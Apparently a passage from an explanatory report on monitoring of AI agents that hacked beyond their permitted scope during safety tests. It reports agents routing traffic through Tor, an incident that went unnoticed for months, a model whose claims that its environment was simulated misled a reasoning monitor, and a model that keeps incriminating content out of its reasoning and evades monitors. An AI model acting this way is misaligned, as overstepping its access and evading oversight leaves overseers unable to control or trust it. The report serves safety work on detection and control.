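AISI's security staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring triggered the alert after detecting traffic going through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, the alert might have come later or not at all. A member of the public exposed the malicious code, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

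Monitoring was even less effective in the other incidents. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents until a week after it ended, and Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic has since tested whether its current safeguards would have caught its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like, and a monitor may do worse against a new kind of failure.

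Other monitors read the model's reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims that its environment was simulated led the monitor to treat it as simulated. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when researchers tell it to. A monitor that checks where the agent's traffic is going doesn't rely on the agent's explanation for sending it there.

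AISI is now building monitoring meant to detect and block harmful agents during a run, and controls on when agents can reach the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It has also begun to check that each task can be solved within the permitted scope. Turning off internet access does not guard against mistakes inside the simulated network, such as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.
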